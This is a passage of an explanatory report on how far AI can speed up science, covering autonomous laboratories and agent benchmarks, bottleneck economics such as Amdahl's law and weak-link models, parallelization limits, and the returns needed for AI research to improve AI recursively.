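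The count also leaves out the work done before the first experiment and after the last. Somebody has to build the equipment, decide which variables to include and connect the optimizer to the instruments. Möller and colleagues observe that this still tends to require programming and optimization skills that many chemists don't have, so they built an agent to do it. In their test, the agent set up and supervised a five-day campaign in a flow reactor, where chemicals react while being pumped through thin tubes. It raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent. The campaign consisted of just 23 experiments, fewer than five a day, and it cost less and used less starting material than one directed by people.

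### Autonomous Science Bench

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, October 2026) tests whether AI agents can choose experiments well when they can run only a limited number. It has six campaigns, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science, built from published laboratory studies. An agent starts with some measured examples and orders batches of tests from a simulated laboratory over three or four rounds, receiving the results of each batch before ordering the next. It can test at most 11 percent of the available designs. At the end it must also submit a model that predicts how well other designs would do.

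The agent passes only if it gets through two gates. The discovery gate depends on the designs it tested, and usually requires that enough of them were good. The learning gate depends on how well its model ranks designs that it could not test. The ranking score is $G/G_{\text{best}}$, with

$$G = \frac{g_1}{\log_2 2} + \frac{g_2}{\log_2 3} + \cdots + \frac{g_k}{\log_2 (k+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ measures how far the true quality of the design the model ranks $i$th exceeds a baseline, and it is zero for a design below the baseline. Only the top $k$ places count, where $k$ is 20 or 100 depending on the campaign. A design counts half as much in third place as in first. $G_{\text{best}}$ is the value of $G$ for a perfect ranking, which therefore scores 1.

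An agent can do well on one gate and badly on the other. It might find one rich region and test many similar designs there, without learning what makes other designs good. Or it might spread its tests so evenly that it learns the general pattern but finds few winners. Wen and Liu ran ten combinations of model and agent software three times on each campaign, for 180 trials in all. Only 51 passed:

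| Campaign | Designs available | Tests allowed | Passed, of 30 | Failed discovery only | Failed learning only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease enzymes | 20,000 | 4 rounds of 96 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Biosensors | 677 | 3 rounds of 10 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Catalysts that turn CO₂ into propylene | 736 | 3 rounds of 20 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Conditions for Suzuki reactions, which join carbon atoms | 2,764 | 4 rounds of 48 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
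| Oxygen-producing catalysts | 3,419 | 4 rounds of 48 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Magnetic alloys | 604 | 4 rounds of 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed 72 percent of its trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67 percent. No other agent reached 50 percent. The magnetic alloys were the hardest because good ones occur in two separate regions, and the published literature points to only one. In nine of the 30 trials, the agent never reached the second region. Sonnet 5.5 failed on the enzymes because most of the good ones it found were closely related. It found 195, more than the 190 required, but they belonged to only 142 families, short of the required 175.

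The biosensor campaign shows that a short loop gives an agent little chance to recover from a poor start. An agent had to find 21 good designs in 30 tests. In the successful trials, on average about 70 percent of the designs in the first batch were good. The unsuccessful trials reached that rate only in the third and last batch, too late to meet the target. The agents in those trials had learned from their results but needed one or two more rounds.

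Five of the campaigns replay recorded measurements, and the propylene campaign uses a computer model of the catalyst. The laboratory never breaks down, and in the replayed campaigns results arrive at once, so the tests measure judgment under a budget and provide little evidence of how fast a real campaign would run. The experiments are public, so a model may have seen some in training, although Wen and Liu blocked known sources of the answers and checked that prediction without any measurements would fail. No human experts tried the campaigns. Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours for each, but don't know how often one would pass.

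### Chemists against a language model

In July 2026, the Liverpool group reported a comparison between a language model and human chemists, again using a mobile robot to study hydrogen production. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues allowed up to ten ingredients per recipe from a list of 25. The model, GPT-5.1, chose the first 23 batches of 16 samples each. A team of chemists then chose ten more batches, or 160 experiments, and the model did the same in two separate runs, all starting from the same data.

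The group then made the best recipe from each branch 15 more times. The chemists' recipe produced an average of 126 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, with a standard deviation of 8. The recipes from the model's two runs averaged 117 and 103, with standard deviations of 17 and 15. The chemists' lead over the first run is less than two standard errors, so it could partly be luck. Their lead over the second is much less likely to be due to luck.

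The chemists explored more widely than the model, trying 88 different recipes against 75 and 64 in the model's two runs. Their notes list 26 hypotheses, the first being that an ingredient that had helped one light-absorbing material would also help three related ones. It did, and a related material became the basis of their best recipe once they had also raised the amount of platinum severalfold. The model mostly tried variations on the recipe that was already performing best, although it was instructed to seek substantial improvements instead of fine-tuning.

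It also made mistakes that only people caught. Before the first experiment, it treated the weight of a platinum salt as all platinum, and so underestimated how much platinum every sample would need. Its thirteenth batch was identical to the twelfth. Near the end of one run, it went back to an older recipe for the remaining batches, even though more platinum had worked better. The group attributes this to the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) and to a data-analysis tool that failed to run.

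But the chemists spent about 35 person-hours, spread over almost three weeks, reviewing data and discussing what to try. The model needed about one hour of reasoning, and its runs got through experiments twice as fast, according to Möller and colleagues. Both sides had the same number of experiments. If they had instead had the same number of days, the model could have run about twice as many experiments as the chemists, and might have closed the gap or kept testing minor variations. GPT-5.1 is also considerably older than the best models in Autonomous Science Bench, and only one team of chemists took part.

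Some researchers doubt that language models learn from experimental results at all. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu replaced the true results with randomly shuffled ones. Their agents did just as well, so they must have relied on what they already knew. Standard optimization methods, which do use the results, consistently beat the agents.

The Liverpool data suggest the opposite. Yeow and colleagues restarted the model 20 times at the beginning of the campaign and 20 times after batch 23. The number of proposals that combined the four ingredients of what became the best early recipe rose from 2 of 320 to 194 of 320. The two studies' results may differ because Gupta and colleagues tested open-source models in 2025. They may also differ because GPT-5.1 could read its own earlier conclusions as well as the data.

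Combining language models with Bayesian optimization seems to work better than ordinary Bayesian optimization. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026), a language model supplied hypotheses to start the search and an optimizer helped refine it. The combination beat the optimizer alone on a hydrogen-production problem and a simulated game of pétanque, especially in the early rounds. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make the predictions that a Gaussian process normally makes. In live experiments, this method came close to the highest yield physically possible within six rounds from a pool of 3,700 candidates, and in ten rounds from a pool of 360,000. Searching a pool almost a hundred times larger took only four more rounds, which is useful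 for loops whose rounds are slow.

### What breaks

A-Lab runs through the night, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it, and the robots can't always reset themselves. When they can't, Scientific American reports, a graduate student gets an email and a message, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. In the early days, one machine couldn't take commands from a computer, so the team attached a fake finger to press its button.

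Powders are especially hard to dispense accurately because they clump and flow unevenly, and many materials, including those A-Lab makes, start as powders. When the Liverpool group compared the amounts its robot had dispensed with the amounts in the recipes, only 0.3 percent of liquid doses were badly wrong, but 28 percent of powder doses were off by at least 0.2 milligrams, in recipes that could call for as little as 0.4 milligrams. The software received the actual weights, so it could account for the errors, but the intended recipe went untested whenever a dose was wrong.

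The biggest setback in that campaign came from a detector that could not measure large amounts of hydrogen correctly, so the best samples all looked less productive than they were. People noticed the problem because a peak in the instrument's chart had split. The model received only the area under the peak, so it could not detect the split. The researchers shortened the time under the lamp from 60 minutes to 15 and spent three batches, or 48 experiments, measuring how the best recipes performed under the new conditions. Without their intervention, the model would have kept optimizing a measurement that could barely rise.

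Software can sometimes catch such faults itself. The agent that Möller and colleagues built was adjusting a liquid so that its droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. Partway through, it detected faulty measurements, corrected the problem and reached 67.8 degrees. It concluded that the available ingredients probably could not get closer to the target, and recommended changing them. In the flow-chemistry campaign, however, a technician had to confirm that the right vials were in the right places before any reaction could begin.

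The need to restock routine supplies also limits how long a laboratory can run without people. In Liverpool, people replaced the stock solutions at least every four days. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California still employs an automation engineer and a microbiologist to run its automated system for isolating microbes from the guts of cattle. This is a small staff for the amount of work, but ten such systems might need ten engineers, and an AI can't copy engineers as easily as it can copy itself.

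### How much faster?

Most reported gains in speed are in the number of experiments. According to Scientific American, A-Lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week and has several drug candidates in clinical trials. Figures for whole projects are far lower. The drug company Roche says AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster than usual, and Michael Witherell, who directs the national laboratory that helps run A-Lab, wants to show that AI can double the pace of science. These figures can all be right, because a research project also involves finding a good question, building equipment and convincing other people of the answer.

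Some of the people building these laboratories doubt that science most needs more experiments. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences thinks most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, and that simply running more experiments will lead only to slightly better drugs. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, is frustrated that 90 percent of experiments fail. Automation could allow many more experiments at the same failure rate, but he would rather build better models of disease so that fewer fail. Beam's view is more favorable to a fast take-off, because AI companies know how to increase intelligence, whereas Ringeisen's approach requires someone to collect better data about human disease.

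No one has yet timed one of these laboratories against a conventional one from the same question to an answer that outsiders accept. The Liverpool comparison came closest, but it began with a working robot, a list of ingredients and 23 batches of data, and it ended with a recipe that had passed 15 repeat tests on the same equipment. Its timing excluded the years of building beforehand and the checks by other laboratories afterward.

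## How much a slow experimental step limits the whole loop

A short formula shows how much time faster thinking can save in a research project. If the project needs $n$ passes through the loop, one after another, the time to a result is

$$T = n\,(t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{execute}} + t_{\text{measure}})$$

Suppose a laboratory needs 30 passes to develop a coating that keeps steel from rusting. In each pass, the researchers spend four days studying the last results and choosing the next recipe, five days applying the coating and exposing it to salt spray, and one day measuring the rust. The project takes 300 days. If an AI could study the results and choose the next recipe instantly, each pass would take six days and the project would take 180, making it 1.67 times as fast. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that 15 passes were enough, the project would take 90 days, making it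 3.33 times as fast as the original.

Faster thinking can save at most the four days in each pass, but better thinking can reduce $n$, which also saves days of salt-spray testing. How far $n$ can fall depends on how well reasoning and simulation can replace experiments.

Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $S$ times as fast, then

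$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/S}$$

In the coating laboratory, $f$ is 0.4. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as the researchers speeds up the loop by a factor of 1.56, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 1.66. The first tenfold improvement saves more than three and a half days per pass, and the second saves less than nine hours. To fit a century of such work into a decade, the laboratory would have to finish in 30 days. At six days per pass, it would have to find its coating in five passes instead of 30.

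The engineer Karthik Duraisamy applies the law to whole fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He supposes that AI could speed up 90 percent of the work that holds back pure mathematics, which would allow progress up to 10 times as fast. For commercial aviation he supposes 30 percent, because companies also have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and retrain pilots. Even a perfect AI would then make aviation progress only 1.4 times as fast. These percentages are illustrative, and Duraisamy accepts that they could change if AI became able to remove some of the other obstacles.

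Amdahl's law overstates the gain if people already think while experiments run. If the coating researchers plan the next recipe during the salt spray test, planning faster won't make the result arrive sooner. The law understates the gain if AI improves the experiment itself, for example by discovering that a two-day salt spray test predicts the result of a five-day one.

### A ceiling on unlimited thinking

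Researchers can often trade thinking for experiments, for instance by spending a week on old data instead of running another test. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \big(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ is the amount of experimentation, $L$ is the amount of thinking, and $a$ is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1. The number $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are perfect substitutes, so enough thinking can make up for having no experiments. Below zero they are complements, so research needs both. The further $\rho$ falls, the more closely output depends on whichever input is scarcer.

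Suppose $\rho$ is negative and $L$ grows without limit. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the term with $L$ disappears:

$$Y \to \big(aK^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho} = a^{1/\rho}K$$

Unlimited thinking therefore raises output only to a fixed multiple of $K$. The table shows output for $a = 0.5$, starting from one unit each of thinking, experimentation and output:

| $\rho$ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
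|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A small difference in $\rho$ determines whether research can only double in speed or can speed up 32-fold. But with ten times as much thinking, the speed-ups in the three rows are still fairly close, so a field that has seen only a modest increase in thinking would provide little evidence about which row it is in. This is one reason economists and forecasters still disagree about $\rho$ in AI research, where the experiments are training runs and $K$ is mostly computing power.

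When $\rho = -1$, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. With $a = 0.6$, $K = 1$ and $L = S$, it gives the coating laboratory's speed-up, $1/(0.6 + 0.4/S)$.

The ceiling on output is proportional to $K$, so a country with unlimited AI researchers could still double its output by doubling its laboratories. That would take construction workers, equipment and time, but no further progress in AI.

### Weak links in research and in the economy

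Economists call tasks like the salt-spray test weak links, because the slowest tasks hold back the whole process. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and assumes that a research team spends a fixed budget as effectively as it can. His parameter $\theta$ plays the same role as $\rho$. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and nothing else changed, research would speed up by a factor of

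$$(1-s)^{1/\theta - 1}$$

where $s$ is the share of the budget now spent on those tasks. Labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones often sets $s$ to one third. With $\theta = -1$, infinitely good machines would make research 2.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.5 for the same share. The difference arises because the machine tasks become practically free, so the team can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and do 1.5 times as much of them. This works if the team can buy more of whatever is slow, such as a second salt-spray chamber, but spending more doesn't make steel rust faster.

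The figure of 2.25 also assumes that every research machine becomes infinitely good. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes and particle accelerators do the other half no better than before, the factor falls to 1.44.

Research speeds up much more when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If infinitely capable machines kept their current tasks and took over a quarter of the human ones, research could become four times as fast. It could become ten times as fast if they took over about half, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 percent. Jones applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a data center holds millions of AI geniuses. However clever they were, the geniuses would not speed up research tenfold if people still had to do more than half of their present research tasks.

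These factors describe the initial acceleration. If each advance makes the next one harder, as seems to have happened in computer chips and the whole economy, the acceleration will fade. But even a small lasting increase would matter. Jones points out that if productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, living standards would rise almost 50-fold in 150 years. At 1.8 percent they would rise about 15-fold.

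The value $\theta = -1$ comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found a negative $\theta$ in every field and a median of about −1. But they compared teams with different combinations of people, so the result is only indirect evidence about combining people with AI. Jones also gives an example from his own work. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. The example is good evidence that economics has weak links, but it can't distinguish a $\theta$ of −1 from one of −0.5.

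Weak links in the wider economy then limit how much new inventions raise output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate the size of this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They assume that different kinds of work are even harder to substitute for each other than in the last row of the table, with a $\rho$ of about −2.3. In their model, AI that did a third of the economy's work infinitely well would raise total output by less than 20 percent. If AI did 95 percent of all tasks infinitely well and could never do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the last 5 percent.

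Jones and Tonetti also model a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, annual growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. In either case, the model produces an explosion only if machines take over the last weak links. The results depend on an estimate of how fast machines have replaced labor since 1950. Jones and Tonetti made this estimate by querying ChatGPT, and they call the measurement heroic.

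In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much faster take-off from a model that also allows for bottlenecks. They simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. Adding bottlenecks didn't change this as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough. Economists who agree that bottlenecks exist can therefore still disagree by decades about take-off, because they expect the bottlenecks to last for different lengths of time.

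Some limits on the loop that look permanent may be temporary. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that although computers invert matrices very quickly, people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But the Swedish yeast laboratory already generates its own hypotheses, so AI may take over choosing them well before anyone finds a way to grow yeast in a minute.

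### How many researchers can work at once

More equipment can shorten a project by running tests side by side, but only up to a point. Suppose the coating project requires 600 tests. With 20 salt-spray chambers it takes 30 passes, and with 200 chambers it would take three if no test depended on the results of another. But suppose the best coating combines eight discoveries, each of which makes sense only after the one before. The project then needs at least eight passes. In general,

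$$n \ge \max\!\left(\frac{N}{p},\, d\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tests, $p$ is how many can run at once, and $d$ is the serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the last. With eight six-day passes, the project takes at least 48 days. It needs 75 chambers to get there, and a 76th won't save any time.

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that most growth models leave out this limit. The models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of progress. But they assume that with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which would not be twice as productive ten minutes later however many of today's engineers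 joined the staff. The engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. A second robot is as useful as the first, but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. Trammell therefore adds a new quantity to the usual model, parallelization technology, which is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. If $R$ is the supply of researchers and equipment, and $P$ is the amount that research can absorb with the available parallelization technology, the effective input is

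$$E = \min(R, P)$$

An accurate simulator of the robot factory would raise $P$, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping production. Trammell's example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing power by coordinating many AI agents. The limit can therefore be raised, but doing so takes research, which has its own serial steps.

AI research has serial depth too, even though its experiments run on computers. A training run contains long chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. More chips allow more runs at once, but making a single run much shorter requires technical advances such as faster chips. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each limited to two values, would have $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible versions, far too many to store, let alone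 test.

The other constraint in AI research is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Unlike a new human researcher, a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together productively. But copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually.

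The effect on take-off depends on how fast $P$ grows once AI does the research. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The limit doesn't matter, and the usual models are right |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

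Trammell thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion anyway. He objects to the evidence forecasters use to predict when it will happen. They estimate from history how progress responds to additional researchers, but he thinks there were usually more ways to use researchers than researchers available. If so, the historical record contains little information about what happens when researchers suddenly become plentiful. The limit also applies only to the number of researchers working at once, so progress could still accelerate if each AI researcher became much more perceptive.

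Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, but Trammell proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. They would record the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raised it. The main difficulty would be separating the effect of crowding from the slowdown that occurs as easy improvements run out. Starting every group from the same code would help. The experiment would test coordination well, but because a small model trains quickly, it would show little about fields in which each step takes months.

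### Mathematics and the laboratory

If slow experiments are the main constraint, AI should speed up fields most when their ideas can be checked quickly. Mathematics fits this prediction. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, according to Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one of that day's proofs. It settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says such software has made results much easier to check, and predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will accelerate first for this reason.

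Calculations in theoretical physics don't need a laboratory either. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, Matt von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his former field. Researchers knew in principle how to solve it, but the computation seemed out of reach. Claude met the challenge within about a month by calculating, to very high precision, how particles interact in a simplified theory.

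Easy checking also makes AI better at mathematics, because a developer can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it whenever a checker accepts the answer. Duraisamy expects AI to take over tasks for which success is clear and easy to recognize. Progress in mathematics could therefore be fast both because the loop is short and because the models are unusually good at the subject. If models were equally good at chemistry, chemistry would also speed up, though not as much.

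*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where software can generate and score large numbers of candidates at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Chip design is a mixed case because much of the design work happens on a computer, but testing a chip, like testing a drug, requires physical processes (Oettl, 2026, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*).

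The best evidence so far about where scientists get stuck is a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, reported by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*. Respondents said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

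Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and AI increases the number its researchers think of from 10 to 15. The backlog then grows by five a month, even though the laboratory is testing as many hypotheses as before. It may even make more discoveries, because it can now pick the 10 most promising. A growing backlog therefore suggests that testing has become the bottleneck, but it doesn't mean science has stopped speeding up.

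A survey like this can show where scientists feel held up, but not how much faster they make discoveries, because it relies on their own estimates and has no comparison group working without AI. Peter Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Codreanu and colleagues recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. A backlog can also grow because AI suggests many ideas that aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

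The same weakness is greater in surveys about the future. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the scientists who answered an OpenAI survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and the survey question recorded their expectations, not measured gains.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) tries to estimate how much AI increases research output, using an economic model based on how researchers used Claude in about 207,000 sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI was least able to do, which included most physical work. In the model, present AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did everything except the physical steps, output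 in these fields would rise at most 15- or 16-fold. These figures are scenarios that depend on how hard it is for researchers to work around the tasks AI can't do.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomized trial, which provides the comparison group that the surveys lack. Researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access were more likely to use AI to clean data, analyze it and check their results. They started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

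The extra projects may have got stuck at a later stage, such as collecting data or writing up the results. They may also need more time, since a social science paper often takes years and the trial lasted six months. Counting the papers again in two or three years would help distinguish a bottleneck from a delay.

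## When the research improves the AI that carries it out

Most fast take-off scenarios begin with AI research because its experiments are computations. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give an example in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose experiments. A researcher has about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must pick 500 million to train a small language model to predict well-written text in all nine languages. Each experiment consists of choosing the text, training the model and calculating its score. The whole project must fit into 40 hours of computation on one chip. An AI agent can carry out every step by writing and running code, so the research loop can run without a robot.

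Davidson and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI companies to automate this loop first. The companies can study their own researchers at work and produce the training data themselves. In chipmaking, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms.

A short loop makes research fast, but whether research then keeps accelerating depends on how much each additional unit of research improves the AI.

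### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With $A$ for efficiency, $R$ for cumulative effort and $t_n$ for the time the $n$th doubling of effort takes,

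$$A \propto R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{t_{n+1}}{t_n} = 2^{\,1-r}$$

Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of $2^r$. If $r$ is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows five doublings, assuming that the first takes a year:

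| Doubling of effort | Months, $r = 1.4$ | Efficiency afterward | Months, $r = 0.7$ | Efficiency afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 2.6× | 12.0 | 1.6× |
| 2 | 9.1 | 7.0× | 14.8 | 2.6× |
| 3 | 6.9 | 18× | 18.2 | 4.3× |
| 4 | 5.2 | 49× | 22.4 | 7.0× |
| 5 | 4.0 | 128× | 27.6 | 11× |

With $r = 1.4$, software becomes 128 times as efficient in just over three years, compared with 11 times in almost eight years with $r = 0.7$. Progress can't keep accelerating when $r$ is below 1, but it can still be large, and it could be fast at first if a much larger workforce of AI researchers had already replaced the human one.

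The formula leaves out delays. With $r = 1.4$, the sixth doubling would take three months, about as long as training a new frontier model. From then on, progress could accelerate only if training runs became shorter or if AI relied on improvements that don't need a new run. Davidson and colleagues think some of these improvements could take a day to build and test.

They cite an estimate of 1.2 for $r$, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and figures from the research institute Epoch AI of 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. They conclude that software alone has roughly a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration if neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

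The ranges are wide because both quantities behind $r$ are hard to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that during steady growth, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows. If research effort triples every year, an estimate of threefold efficiency growth a year makes $r$ 1, and an estimate of tenfold growth makes it about 2.1. A third estimate, which covers only small training runs, is 1.5-fold a year and would make $r$ about 0.4. Research effort is uncertain too, because AI companies don't publish how much computing power they use to run AI researchers.

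The historical record also comes from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some improvements work better in larger training runs, so they might have been worth less if training runs had stayed the same size. Forethought, which published the three-loop analysis by Davidson and colleagues, acknowledges that progress might be half as fast with fixed computing power. This would halve $r$, turning 1.2 into 0.6.

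Another uncertain assumption is that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. This is false as long as people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If $r$ is about 1, the loop sustains itself only if each point makes research about 15 percent more productive, because 4.5 such gains compound to a doubling. They estimate a gain of about 9 percent per point, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort only about 1.5-fold, which is too little to sustain the loop. The estimate depends on engineers' beliefs about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising.

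### Three loops, two of them through factories

AI can also improve itself by way of better chips or more chips. Davidson and colleagues compare these two loops with the software loop. Their measure of growth is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency:

| Loop | Work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
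| Software | Research on algorithms and data | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | $10^{12}$-fold |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and chipmaking machines | Months to adapt factories, and about a year to replace the stock of chips | 65% | $10^{6}$-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a chip factory | 80% | $10^{5}$-fold on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of all research inputs for computer hardware produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. Some of those inputs were laboratories and equipment, so doubling the thinking alone must produce fewer, but Davidson and colleagues still expect more than one. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster.

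Both loops, however, depend on physical work and resources. Engineers would have to test, assemble and install any new chipmaking machine that AI designed, and more production also requires ore, buildings and electricity. If the software loop proves too weak, AI progress will depend on these slower loops.

Davidson and colleagues consider a mixed outcome fairly plausible, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. Progress picks up again only as chips improve and factories multiply, so AI far beyond human ability would arrive after a long industrial expansion. They also describe a faster path, in which the software burst is large enough to produce technology that shortens the delays in making chips.

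### Computing power as the bottleneck

Even the software loop depends on a physical input, the chips that run its experiments. If an AI company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of those researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

Under the constant-elasticity formula, with $\rho = -0.2$ and equal weights on thinking and computing power, even unlimited thinking makes research only about 30 times as fast. Epoch AI pointed to a lower value, citing a study of American manufacturing which found that workers and equipment replace each other only to a degree that corresponds to $\rho \approx -0.4$. That lowers the ceiling to about six times. Epoch concluded that an explosion would then end before software became ten times as efficient, but acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research itself.

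A ceiling would cap the speed of progress and eventually reduce it. Once extra thinking stopped helping, research on the same chips would slow down, because improvements get harder to find.

Tom Davidson responds in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that manufacturing is a poor guide. Economists usually estimate $\rho$ from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also tend to study short periods. Given more time, firms reorganize to use whatever they have most of, and longer-run estimates of $\rho$ are closer to zero. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganize within days or weeks.

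The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times. At $\rho = -0.4$, that is the most that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could achieve, so either the guess or the value of $\rho$ must be far off, and eight responses are too few to tell which.

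Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs show what works at full scale, and that greater efficiency doesn't make more of these possible. But over the past ten years, the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Fewer such experiments have therefore been possible, yet progress has not slowed.

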